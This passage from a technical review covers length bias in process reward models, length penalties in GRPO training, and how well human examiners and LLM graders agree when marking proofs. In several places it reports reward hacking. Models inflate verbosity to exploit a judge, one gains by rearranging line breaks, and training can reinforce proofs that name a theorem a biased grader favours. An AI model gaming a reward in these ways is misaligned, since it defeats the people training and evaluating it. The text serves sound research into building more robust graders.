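The length of each step can also affect its score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened the steps of existing solutions without changing the number of steps, either by writing each step twice or by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rephrase it in more words. When people checked 300 lengthened steps against the originals, 95.3% had kept their meaning. The PRM consistently scored the longer versions higher. The published plot covers the rephrased steps, some of which may have scored higher because of clearer wording as well as length.

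To remove this bias, the researchers calculate a corrected score for each step:

$$r^*(x) = r(x)\,b(x) - c\,b(x) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

Here r(x) is the PRM's score, ℓ(x) is the number of tokens in the step, and b(x), between 0 and 1, comes from a second, smaller model called the bias estimator. The constants c and α set the strength of the correction. The last term is a plain length penalty. With α = 0.0001, the value that matches the main results, this term lowers the corrected score by 0.01 for every hundred extra tokens.

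The bias estimator is meant to capture wordiness that a token count misses, such as redundant phrasing. Zheng and colleagues train its output to correlate strongly with step length, and add random noise to its input text so that it can't easily evaluate the mathematics. At the same time, they train the PRM's score to correlate with length as little as possible. They also train the product of the two outputs to predict whether the step is correct, so that the PRM doesn't reduce its correlation with length by ignoring the content.

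The first two terms of the formula equal b(x)(r(x) − c). The researchers recommend a c of about 1.1. Since r(x) is below 1, r(x) − c is then always negative, so a larger bias estimate lowers the score. Suppose a 50-token step has r = 0.90 and b = 0.30, and a wordier 100-token version has r = 0.95 and b = 0.40. The corrected scores are −0.065 and −0.070, so the wordier version loses its advantage. With c = 0.7, which worked best for one of the solvers, a larger bias estimate would raise the score of any step the PRM rated above 0.7, so the formula doesn't always work as its derivation suggests.

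Zheng and colleagues tested the corrected PRM by having it use the minimum step score to choose among 16 solutions to each question, eight originals and eight lengthened copies. The table gives average accuracy on MATH500 and GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, with the average length of the chosen solutions in brackets.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Ordinary PRM | With length penalty only | CoLD |
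|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 57.9% (440) | 58.2% (398) | 61.5% (258) |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2% (445) | 48.4% (381) | 49.3% (308) |
| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8% (350) | 44.7% (328) | 45.9% (276) |

The large drop in length is partly due to the design of the test. The test included lengthened copies of solutions, which ordinary use would not, and choosing an original over its copy makes the result shorter without changing whether the answer is right. The gains in accuracy are stronger evidence because they must come from better choices between different solutions. These gains were modest for the two smaller models. With two stronger solvers, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 85.2% to 90.4% and from 89.6% to 91.6%.

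The length penalty alone made little difference to accuracy. Zheng and colleagues warn that it can remove useful reasoning, and cite a fall on MATH500 from 44.8% to 43.2%. But another of their tables gives 44.8% for the same setting, and only that figure fits the average they report. Their experiment with stronger penalties supports the warning better. When they raised α to 0.01 in the full method, average accuracy on Llama's solutions fell to 56.8%, below the ordinary PRM's, and at 0.1 it fell to 53.7%.

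Four other corrections, designed for reward models that score whole responses, did worse than no correction in 11 of 12 comparisons. The bias estimator and penalty usually helped when added to an existing PRM without retraining it, but they lowered one PRM's average accuracy on MetaMath's solutions from 54.3% to 53.4%.

The researchers also used the corrected scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. It became more accurate on MATH500 and wrote shorter solutions than a model trained on the uncorrected scores. This is the most relevant result for training, though it comes from one small model and one test.

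### Graders that mark long steps down

A length penalty assumes that the grader favors long work, but some graders are biased against it. In the experiment by Murugaboopathy and colleagues, GPT-5-mini accepted 83.1% of nearly 600,000 steps, while human experts had accepted 91.3%. The shortfall was about 30 percentage points for steps longer than 200 characters and 7 to 10 points for shorter ones. In the last fifth of a solution, the model accepted 59.9% of the steps, although 92.1% were sound. Restatements in that last fifth had the largest shortfall, 43.9 points. These effects overlap because long steps tend to come late, but a reward based on this grader would penalize harmless repetition as if it were an error, and a length penalty would make the bias worse.

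The researchers then told the grader how its marks had differed from the experts' and had it mark new steps. One round of this feedback reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 7.8 points to 0.9 and halved the false alarms. Their figures imply that the grader caught only about a fifth of the unsound steps both before and after the feedback, so it became more lenient without getting better at telling good steps from bad. Telling it only that it was too strict overall worked as well as describing its bias against particular kinds of step.

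Attempts to remove a preference for length can also go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models that score whole responses. For grade-school problems, they collected incorrect answers averaging 184 words and correct ones averaging 171, then had a language model expand the correct ones to about 477 words. An older reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one much more often when the correct answer had been expanded. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, were biased against length and sometimes preferred a short incorrect answer to a long correct one.

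Fein and colleagues' standard is that length shouldn't change the reward when correctness is the same. To approach this, they find the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long from short correct answers, and remove that component before the model calculates its score. This reduced both kinds of bias without lowering accuracy on answers of normal length. Unlike a fixed penalty per token, the method doesn't depend on the reward model favoring long answers.

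Other researchers want PRMs to penalise unnecessary steps. *PRMBench*, by Song, Su and colleagues (2025), tests whether PRMs can find flaws that GPT-4o inserted into correct solutions. It counts redundant steps as errors, even though they say that such steps "do not affect correctness". On redundancy, people scored 80.2 and 14 PRMs averaged 50.5. The PRMs averaged 60.0 on errors in the mathematics. But a PRM meant to judge validity should accept a valid redundant step, so a low score on redundancy isn't necessarily a fault. A PRM that did well on both parts would give similar scores to a needless step and a false one, and a trainer couldn't tell which had lowered the reward.

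### Putting a price on length

Examiners can ignore length partly because exams are timed, so a candidate who writes out every line has less time for the next question. A model under an outcome reward has no such reason to be brief, and its operator pays for every token.

DeepSeek limited output length when it trained one of its main models, and gave cost as the reason. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares this model with a version called Speciale, which didn't have the same restriction. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with checkable answers, the restricted model got 78.3% right with an average of 27,000 tokens, and Speciale got 84.5% with 45,000. On the February 2025 HMMT competition, the restricted model got 92.5% with 19,000 tokens, and Speciale got 99.2% with 27,000. Speciale's training also included extra techniques for proofs, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

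The simplest way to penalize length is to subtract a fixed amount per token from the outcome reward. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way, with a penalty of 0.005 per token. The last column of the table shows the model's accuracy on GSM8K minus the length penalty.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens | Accuracy minus length charge |
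|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

The model lost a third of its accuracy while its reward went up. With this length penalty, saving 200 tokens raises the reward as much as getting the answer right, and a short wrong answer is penalized less than a long one. The length penalty therefore has to be small compared with the reward for a correct answer, as well as being a separate term.

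A common safeguard is to apply the length penalty only to right answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a right answer of length l scores 1 − γl and a wrong one scores 0. As long as γl is below 1, a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, however short the wrong one is. The paper nevertheless reports that simply combining length and correctness in one reward often makes models worse.

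GRPO's division by the standard deviation suggests one reason. Suppose all four rollouts are correct, three with 100 tokens and one with 200. However small γ is, the long solution gets a credit of −1.73, the same as a wrong answer would get in a group with three right ones. On questions that the model always gets right, the whole training signal comes from the length penalty, and the solution it discourages may be the one that explains its steps. To keep the penalty's effect small, a trainer would have to normalise it separately from correctness or leave out the division.

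The effect of a length penalty on accuracy also depends on the stage of training and the difficulty of the problems. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that shorter rollouts are more often correct at the start of training with a length penalty, so the model can save tokens with little loss of accuracy. This advantage weakens as training with the penalty continues. A larger penalty shortens solutions faster but loses more accuracy for the same reduction in length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares four methods of training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to be brief. All four had lower accuracy than the original model on the two hardest tests, though in one case by only 0.1 points. DLER, one of the four, cut the average length on the hardest test by about three quarters. Its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.5% and from 39.4% to 35.6% on the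 two hardest tests, but rose slightly on the two easier ones.

Researchers have therefore tried to apply the pressure to be brief more selectively. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes penalties that change with the model's current accuracy. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) recommends training the model to shorten solutions and to improve accuracy in separate stages, because brevity makes the model's attempts less varied, and it needs that variety to explore different approaches.

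However, leaving length out of the reward is risky if the grader is biased towards longer answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes verbosity under the most common type of reward hacking. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write practical instructions, using a judge model that looked for serious omissions or mistakes. Without a separate reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer, responses grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times that length, and scores rose in a way that suggested the models were exploiting the judge. Since the task fixed the number of steps, the models probably made the steps longer, as Zheng and colleagues had done by hand. With the length reward, responses stayed close to the reference length and scores still rose by more than 10 points, an improvement that held up when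 other judges marked the responses.

The most careful pricing scheme among these experiments is SWAP, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply only to solutions with right answers. The target length L_target is the median length of the right solutions in the group, so a hard problem gets a longer allowance. A solution of length L that exceeds the target pays a total penalty P, divided among its steps:

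$$P = \lambda\,\frac{L - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}, \qquad r_k = \Delta_k - P\,w_k$$

Here Δ_k is the amount by which step k raises the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer above its previous highest value, or zero if it doesn't exceed that value. The weights w_k add up to 1 and are larger for steps that contributed less. Suppose a solution is 50% longer than the target, λ and the method's temperature are both 1, and only the first of three steps made progress, raising the log-probability by 1. The total penalty is 0.5, of which 0.08 falls on the first step and 0.21 on each of the other two. The steps are chunks of roughly equal length, which also prevents a problem seen in the PURE experiments, where the model gained by rearranging its line breaks.

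On six tests of mathematics, science and coding, training with SWAP raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.3% to 46.5% and cut its average output from 9,988 tokens to 4,367. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 57.8% to 59.5% with half as many tokens. LC-R1, which rewards brevity in the solution as a whole, lowered the two models' accuracy to 40.3% and 55.6% and removed fewer tokens. The methods differ in other ways, and SWAP also rewards progress, so this comparison doesn't show how much dividing the penalty among steps helped.

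SWAP gives the largest penalties to steps that don't make the right answer more likely. This usually catches repetition, but it can also penalise a necessary justification. Checking that x isn't zero may not change the probability a model assigns to its answer, but dividing by x without that check is the kind of flaw that Mang and colleagues found most often. Li and colleagues measured success by answers and working code, so their results wouldn't reveal the loss of such justifications. If the goal is a sound proof, the grader should check that the necessary reasons are present before the reward favours a shorter version.

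## How far markers agree

Two competent markers may disagree about whether a line of a proof is a necessary reason or padding. Exam boards measure these differences and try to limit them. Anyone who trains a model against a grader needs to do the same, because the model learns from the grader's errors as well as its correct marks.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose an expert and three other graders mark the same six olympiad proofs from 0 to 7.

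| Proof | Expert | Scattered grader | Lenient grader | Grader with one blunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Exact agreement** | | 33% | 33% | 83% |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| **Quadratic weighted kappa** | | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| **Bias** | | 0 | +0.67 | +1.00 |

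Exact agreement is the share of proofs that get the same mark from both markers. Mean absolute error is the average distance between their marks. The grader with one blunder has the highest exact agreement because it makes only one mistake, but it also has the largest mean absolute error because that mistake is giving a poor proof full marks.

Exact agreement can also make a useless grader look respectable. One that gave every proof a 1 would match the expert on two of the six, as often as the scattered and lenient graders do. Quadratic weighted kappa guards against this by comparing the disagreements with those expected by chance:

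$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

O_ij is the number of proofs with mark i from the expert and mark j from the grader, E_ij is the number expected if someone shuffled the grader's marks, and N is the number of possible marks, here 8. The weights grow with the square of the error, so a six-point error counts 36 times as much as a one-point error. For the grader with one blunder, the average squared difference is 6. Pairing every mark from the expert with every mark from the grader gives an average of 18.67, so kappa is 1 − 6/18.67, or 0.68. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the grader that always awards 1 point gets exactly 0.

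These three measures barely distinguish the scattered grader from the lenient one. The bias, or average signed difference, does distinguish them, because the scattered grader's errors cancel out while the lenient grader's errors all go the same way.

### Structured exams

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, has estimated how often marking differences change a candidate's grade. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used 16.4 million marks from the exam boards' own quality checks in summer 2017. The chance of receiving the "definitive" grade ranged from 0.52 for an English language and literature qualification to 0.96 for a mathematics one, and the chance of being within one grade of it was above 0.95 for every qualification.

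The definitive mark is the one senior examiners give a response before using it to check other examiners. Some responses have more than one defensible mark, but the boards record only one. Rhead and colleagues therefore call the measure stringent and say the figures would be higher if it allowed for every legitimate mark.

The 0.96 doesn't mean that examiners give the same mark 96% of the time. Suppose the differences between awarded and definitive totals average zero, with a standard deviation of two marks, and each grade covers 30 marks. Only about 20% of candidates would get exactly the definitive total, but about 95% would get the right grade if definitive totals were spread evenly within each grade. Candidates in the middle of a grade would almost always get the right one, while a candidate whose definitive total is exactly on the boundary would have a 40% chance of missing the grade.

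In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had teams of up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts for each of 23 papers. On three boards' mathematics papers for the GCSE, the exam taken at about 16, the differences between the examiners' totals and the principal examiner's had a standard deviation of 1.8% to 2.0% of the available marks, or about a mark and a half on an 80-mark paper. On three history papers for the AS level, usually taken a year or so later, the standard deviation was 10% to 15%. Mathematics exams consist mostly of short questions with objectively correct answers, so examiners have less to disagree about.

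Adding up many small marks also helps. If μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the marking differences on question i, and the differences are independent, then for the whole exam

$$\mu_{\text{total}} = \sum_i \mu_i, \qquad \sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Three equal papers with a spread of 2% each have a combined spread of 1.2%, because some differences cancel. But if the examiners are 2% too generous on all three papers, the total is still 2% too high. In the study by Holmes and colleagues, the examiners' marks on one board's history paper were on average 11.2% of the paper's marks above the principal examiner's. More questions would not have removed that difference.

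Training rewards usually aren't converted into grades, which would hide small differences in marks. GRPO uses the marks directly, so agreement on marks is the relevant comparison. A right-or-wrong reward has only one boundary, but any nearly complete proof is close to it.

### Proofs

Mathematicians agree much less when they mark whole proofs by their own standards. For *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) interviewed four professors, who scored undergraduates' proofs of elementary theorems out of 10. On five of the seven proofs, the scores differed by at least 3 points. The professors agreed that logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding mattered most, and that notation and layout should count for little. The hard part was judging how serious an error was and what thinking had led to it.

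Marks also depend on who the marker thinks wrote the proof. According to *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021), an earlier study, *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* (Miller, Infante and Weber, 2018), found that mathematicians often gave a proof full marks when it was presented as an instructor's but a different score when it was presented as a student's. The 2021 paper re-examines the same interviews to look for the reasons.

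Nine mathematicians at an American university read three short proofs with some details missing. The interviewers first told them that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, and later that a student had written them. Most accepted the colleague's version, and one said she had read it assuming it would be correct. Several thought gaps were fine in a lecture, or even useful, because students could fill them in, but they wanted a student's proof to include the details.

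The mathematicians' standards also depended on the setting and the student. Three were stricter about homework than about a timed exam, and one would accept an incomplete proof from an advanced student but not from a beginner. The mathematicians also differed from one another. One didn't mind a student going straight from "n² is even" to "n is even", while another wanted polished prose and would deduct heavily for a bare series of equations.

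The colleague's version always came first, so some of the criticism of the student's version may come from a second reading. The difference is also partly reasonable, since a lecture explains an idea, while a student's proof has to show understanding. But Davies and colleagues cite research in which mathematicians differed only over unusual cases, such as proofs that rely on a computer or a diagram.

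Instructions for labeling steps should therefore specify how much detail a solution needs and include examples, such as whether "n is even" requires a reason. It also makes sense to hide which model wrote the solution, as English exam boards hide the candidate's name.

### What exam boards do about disagreement

In standardisation, examiners mark a set of practice scripts, and a senior examiner compares their marks with the definitive ones and discusses the differences. Examiners can start the real marking only when the senior examiner is satisfied. People who label steps can do the same with a shared batch of solutions, and write down how they settled each disagreement.

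A model grader can learn from marked examples instead. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in correct competition solutions, which gave them 200 solutions with known target marks. Experts checked 50 of these and gave 67% of them exactly the target mark. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on the examples. On a separate set of solutions marked by people, its kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35, and its average overmarking fell from 3.23 points to 0.27. The training did more to correct the model's overmarking than to improve its judgement of individual proofs.

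**Seeding** checks examiners while they work. The boards add responses that already have definitive marks to each examiner's allocation, typically about 5% of the total, and the examiner can't tell which they are. An examiner whose marks fall outside an agreed tolerance may get guidance or retraining, or may have to stop marking. Researchers training a reasoning model could similarly add expert-marked solutions to those the model grader marks. An unchanged grader doesn't get tired, but the solutions it marks change as the reasoning model learns, so the seeds should come from recent rollouts.

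Senior examiners tend to choose clear-cut responses as seeds, which makes agreement look better than it is. This known weakness would carry over to seeds for a model grader. When Holmes and colleagues used randomly chosen scripts, the spread of the mark differences was about a third larger than in the seeding data for the same papers. Seeds for a model grader should therefore be chosen at random, without excluding awkward solutions.

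The other weakness, which Rhead and colleagues point out, is that an examiner who meets the same seed twice may remember the mark. The trained Qwen grader had a similar advantage, because its training examples included other solutions to the six test problems. Without those examples, its kappa was 0.23 instead of 0.35, though part of the drop may come from having less training data.

**Second marking** means that two examiners mark the same response without seeing each other's marks. Some boards use the senior examiner's mark. Others use the higher of the two unless they are too far apart. Taking the higher mark benefits candidates but would make a poor reward, because the model would only have to fool one of the two graders, so the lower mark is safer in training. Taking the higher mark also inflates scores even when the model isn't trying to fool the graders. If each grader's errors are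 random and normally distributed, the higher of two marks is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average.

In Scotland, markers refer seriously doubtful scripts to a senior examiner. A training system could similarly pass a solution to a stronger grader whenever two weaker ones disagree. If the stronger grader is also unsure, the trainer can leave the solution out of the update, since a rollout, unlike an exam candidate, doesn't have to receive a mark.

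### Errors planted in correct proofs

Ospanov and colleagues tested graders with and without a mark scheme on 48 USAMO solutions from their benchmark, Trojan-Bench. People, rather than a model, had planted the errors in these solutions. The most common were logical gaps (27), misapplied theorems (18) and conceptual errors (12).

Two experts marked all 48 solutions independently. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. The correlation between their marks, which measures how closely the marks rise and fall together, was 0.89, and neither expert was noticeably more generous. Kappa would normally be close to 0.89 in that case, so the experts may agree better than 0.76 suggests. After marking, they discussed their differences and settled on one mark for each solution.

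The researchers compared 20 graders with the agreed marks, counting a model with and without a reasoning phase as two graders. The table shows some of them. All the models had the mark scheme and a reference solution, and their figures are averages over repeated attempts.

| Grader | Kappa | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts, compared with each other | 0.76 | 58% | 0.62 | ±0.08 |
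| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 38% | 1.38 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.61 | 41% | 1.36 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.59 | 40% | 1.47 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 29% | 1.51 | +0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.51 | 28% | 1.62 | +1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 36% | 1.62 | +1.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 0.29 | 24% | 2.29 | +2.07 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 25% | 2.23 | +1.94 |
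| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 17% | 3.10 | +3.06 |
| Prometheus-V2-7B, a small model built for grading | 0.01 | 14% | 2.86 | +1.90 |

No model reached the experts' level, and 18 of the 20 graders were too generous. Gemini 3 Pro matched the agreed mark more often than GPT-5 did but had a lower kappa, because its errors were larger. In RealMath-Eval, a second human marker matched 82% of the marks, while the best model matched 38%.

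The planted errors seem harder to catch than ordinary ones. The smallest average grading error of any model in the table is 1.36 points, compared with the 0.926 Ma and colleagues reported for ProofGrader on proofs written by models. Qwen3.5-9B, before any extra training, had a kappa of 0.70 on those proofs and 0.02 on the planted errors. A good result on one convenient set of proofs is therefore weak evidence of how a grader will do on another.

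Ma and colleagues found that graders were too generous when they had neither a mark scheme nor a reference solution. On the planted errors, however, 14 graders averaged about 1.5 points too high with both and 0.5 points too low with neither. A likely reason is that each solution is an official proof with a flaw added, so nearly every item in the scheme still appears to match something in it.

### Adding up items and missing the fatal error

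The clearest failures come from a problem about sharing cupcakes arranged in a circle. The correct proof builds a network that connects people to groups of neighbouring cupcakes, then applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone with something they will accept. In one version with a planted error, the network connects people to single cupcakes instead. The experts gave this version 0 because the rest of the proof depends on the network.

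With the marking scheme, GPT-5-mini gave no points for defining the network but gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem to it and for the step after that, averaging 5.6 out of 7. With only the problem and the proof, it called the wrong definition a fatal flaw and averaged 0.75. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 0.7 without the scheme and gave full marks in all 16 attempts with it.

Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to how the scheme divides the task. A grader that takes each item separately checks whether the proof uses Hall's theorem, which it does. Without the scheme, the grader has to judge the argument as a whole. They say larger models carry an early error through to the later items, but in one of their own examples, Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, gives the cupcake proof 6 points by majority vote.

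Gemini's explanation was that the later steps were sound despite the faulty set-up. A school examiner might give follow-through credit for those steps, but an olympiad marker wouldn't, because they prove nothing about the cupcakes. A marking scheme for a model grader therefore needs to specify which items can no longer earn credit when an earlier one fails.

Taking a majority vote of 16 attempts didn't reduce Gemini's overmarking. Over the 48 solutions, a single attempt marked 1.35 points too high on average, and the majority vote marked 1.38 too high. A vote can only remove errors that differ between attempts, and all 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the solutions. The researchers used a setting that makes a model's responses less varied, so other settings might produce more disagreement.

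### Making a case for every mark

To counter this, Ospanov and colleagues built MABGrader, which makes the model argue for each mark before choosing one. The model writes eight justifications, one for each mark from 0 to 7, and then acts as a judge that rates how fair a justification is. A multi-armed bandit, a method for dividing a limited number of trials between several options, decides which justification to rate next. After rating each one once, it picks the mark g with the highest value of

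$$\hat{\mu}_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

where μ̂_g is the average rating so far on a scale from 0 to 1, N_g is the number of ratings, and t is the round. The second term is large for marks with few ratings, so the method doesn't drop an option after one unlucky result. The researchers used 16 ratings and set c to 0.25.

The table compares it with a majority vote of 16 attempts that used ProofGrader's instructions.

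| Model | Vote: kappa | Vote: bias | MABGrader: kappa | MABGrader: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | +1.33 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | +1.89 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | +2.21 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

The method helped the three generous graders but made little difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already slightly strict. In its case for giving the cupcake proof a 0, Gemini explained that Hall's theorem is meaningless on the wrong network. The case for a 6 depended on the assumption that the student had silently corrected the definition, and the judge rated that case poorly.

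Some of the improvement comes from MABGrader's rule of choosing the lowest mark when several have the same rating. Gemini had given another proof 7 in every attempt, and in one it dismissed an algebraic error as a slip of the pen. The judge rated the cases for 5 and 7 equally, so MABGrader chose 5, which was also the experts' mark. The rule works because most of these graders are too generous, and it may explain why Qwen ended up almost a point too strict.

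The bandit itself mainly saves computing. When Qwen rated every justification five times, for a total of 40 ratings, kappa was 0.56, almost the same as the bandit achieved with 16. The researchers chose c using the same 48 solutions, so the results may be slightly optimistic. The computing required is a serious obstacle to using the method in training, because eight justifications and 16 ratings for each of the 1,024 proofs in a QED-Nano training batch would take nearly 25,000 model calls.

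### Strict and liberal instructions

Models can also mark more harshly than people. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six models mark 28 scripts from a university discrete mathematics exam, which had seven questions on topics such as proof, probability and shortest paths. The models were often harsher than the human markers under strict instructions, which asked for explicit evidence and complete justification. The researchers then wrote liberal instructions, which allowed credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation or presentation. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

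| Model | Per question, strict | Per question, liberal | Exam total, strict | Exam total, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

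Even the most accurate totals differed from the human totals by 8 points on average, and the human totals covered a range of only about 30 points. No model matched the human mark exactly on more than 22% of individual questions on average. Each script has only one set of human marks, so some of the disagreement may come from the human markers.

With the strict instructions, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking was off by 2.29 points per question. Over seven questions that adds up to 16.0, and its actual error on the total was 15.96. Almost none of the error cancelled out, so on a typical script nearly all its errors must have gone in the same direction. If the errors had been independent and centred on zero, the total would have been off by only 6 or 7 points.

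The liberal instructions brought every model's marks closer to the human marks, unsurprisingly, since the researchers wrote them after seeing that the strict ones were too harsh. But the liberal instructions didn't reliably improve the ranking of the students. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. This matters for rewards because GRPO depends on how solutions compare with each other, and a grader's marks can get closer to human marks on average while ranking the solutions less accurately.

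Sapkota and Murshed also recommend that an instructor review uncertain scores and cases where similar answers got different marks. They describe a procedure for finding these cases but did not test it.

### Which errors a reward can tolerate

Random errors slow training down but don't necessarily misdirect it. Suppose a right-or-wrong grader accepts a wrong solution with probability f and rejects a right one with probability n, whatever else the solution contains. The expected reward is 1 − n for a right solution and f for a wrong one, so the difference is

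$$(1 - n) - f$$

With n = 0.1 and f = 0.2, the difference falls from 1 to 0.7. Right solutions still earn more on average, though the model needs more samples to learn from them. Wrong solutions would earn more on average only if n + f exceeded 1.

GRPO amplifies this noise by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If every rollout in a group is wrong and the grader accepts one by mistake, that rollout gets as much credit as a single correct rollout would. But the effects of these mistakes on training cancel out over many groups if the grader is equally likely to make them on any rollout.

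A constant bias does even less harm. If the grader adds one point to every solution, the group's mean also rises by one point, so the credit doesn't change. In an exam, an extra point for everyone would lift some candidates over a grade boundary.

Grading errors are dangerous when they depend on something the model can change. Suppose a grader adds two points whenever a proof names Hall's theorem, and two of four rollouts name it.

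| Rollout | Deserved mark | Credit from deserved marks | Awarded mark | Credit from awarded marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 2 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| C, names the theorem | 1 | −1 | 3 | +1 |
| D, names the theorem | 1 | −1 | 3 | +1 |

Training now reinforces the two worse proofs. Once every rollout names the theorem, the extra points cancel, as any constant bias does, but by then the model has learned to name it. Monte Carlo labels contain the same kind of error when a faulty step gets credit because the model later repairs it.

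Repeated grading doesn't solve this. If a grader has bias b on some kind of solution and random errors with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average of k gradings is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

When b and σ are both 1, increasing the number of gradings from one to 16 reduces the squared error from 2 to 1.06, and more gradings cannot reduce it below 1. Exam boards have an advantage because they can split a script's questions among several examiners, whose biases partly cancel. In simulations by Holmes and colleagues, this reduced the spread of whole-script differences by 10% on average, but by only 2% in mathematics.

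A panel of different models would help less if the models make the same mistakes. On Trojan-Bench, with the mark scheme available, the average correlation was 0.64 between two models' marks and 0.50 between a model's marks and the experts'. The models therefore probably share some of their errors, and a majority vote would keep any error that most of them make.

An error that looks random in a test of agreement can also become systematic in training. If one examiner misreads a script, the next probably won't, but a model grader tends to repeat itself, as Gemini did on most of the 48 solutions. If a rollout benefits from such an error, training makes similar rollouts more likely, and the grader marks them up again. Researchers who can get expert marks for only a few solutions during training should therefore include some with unusually high rewards, where an error that the model has learned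 to exploit is most likely to show up.
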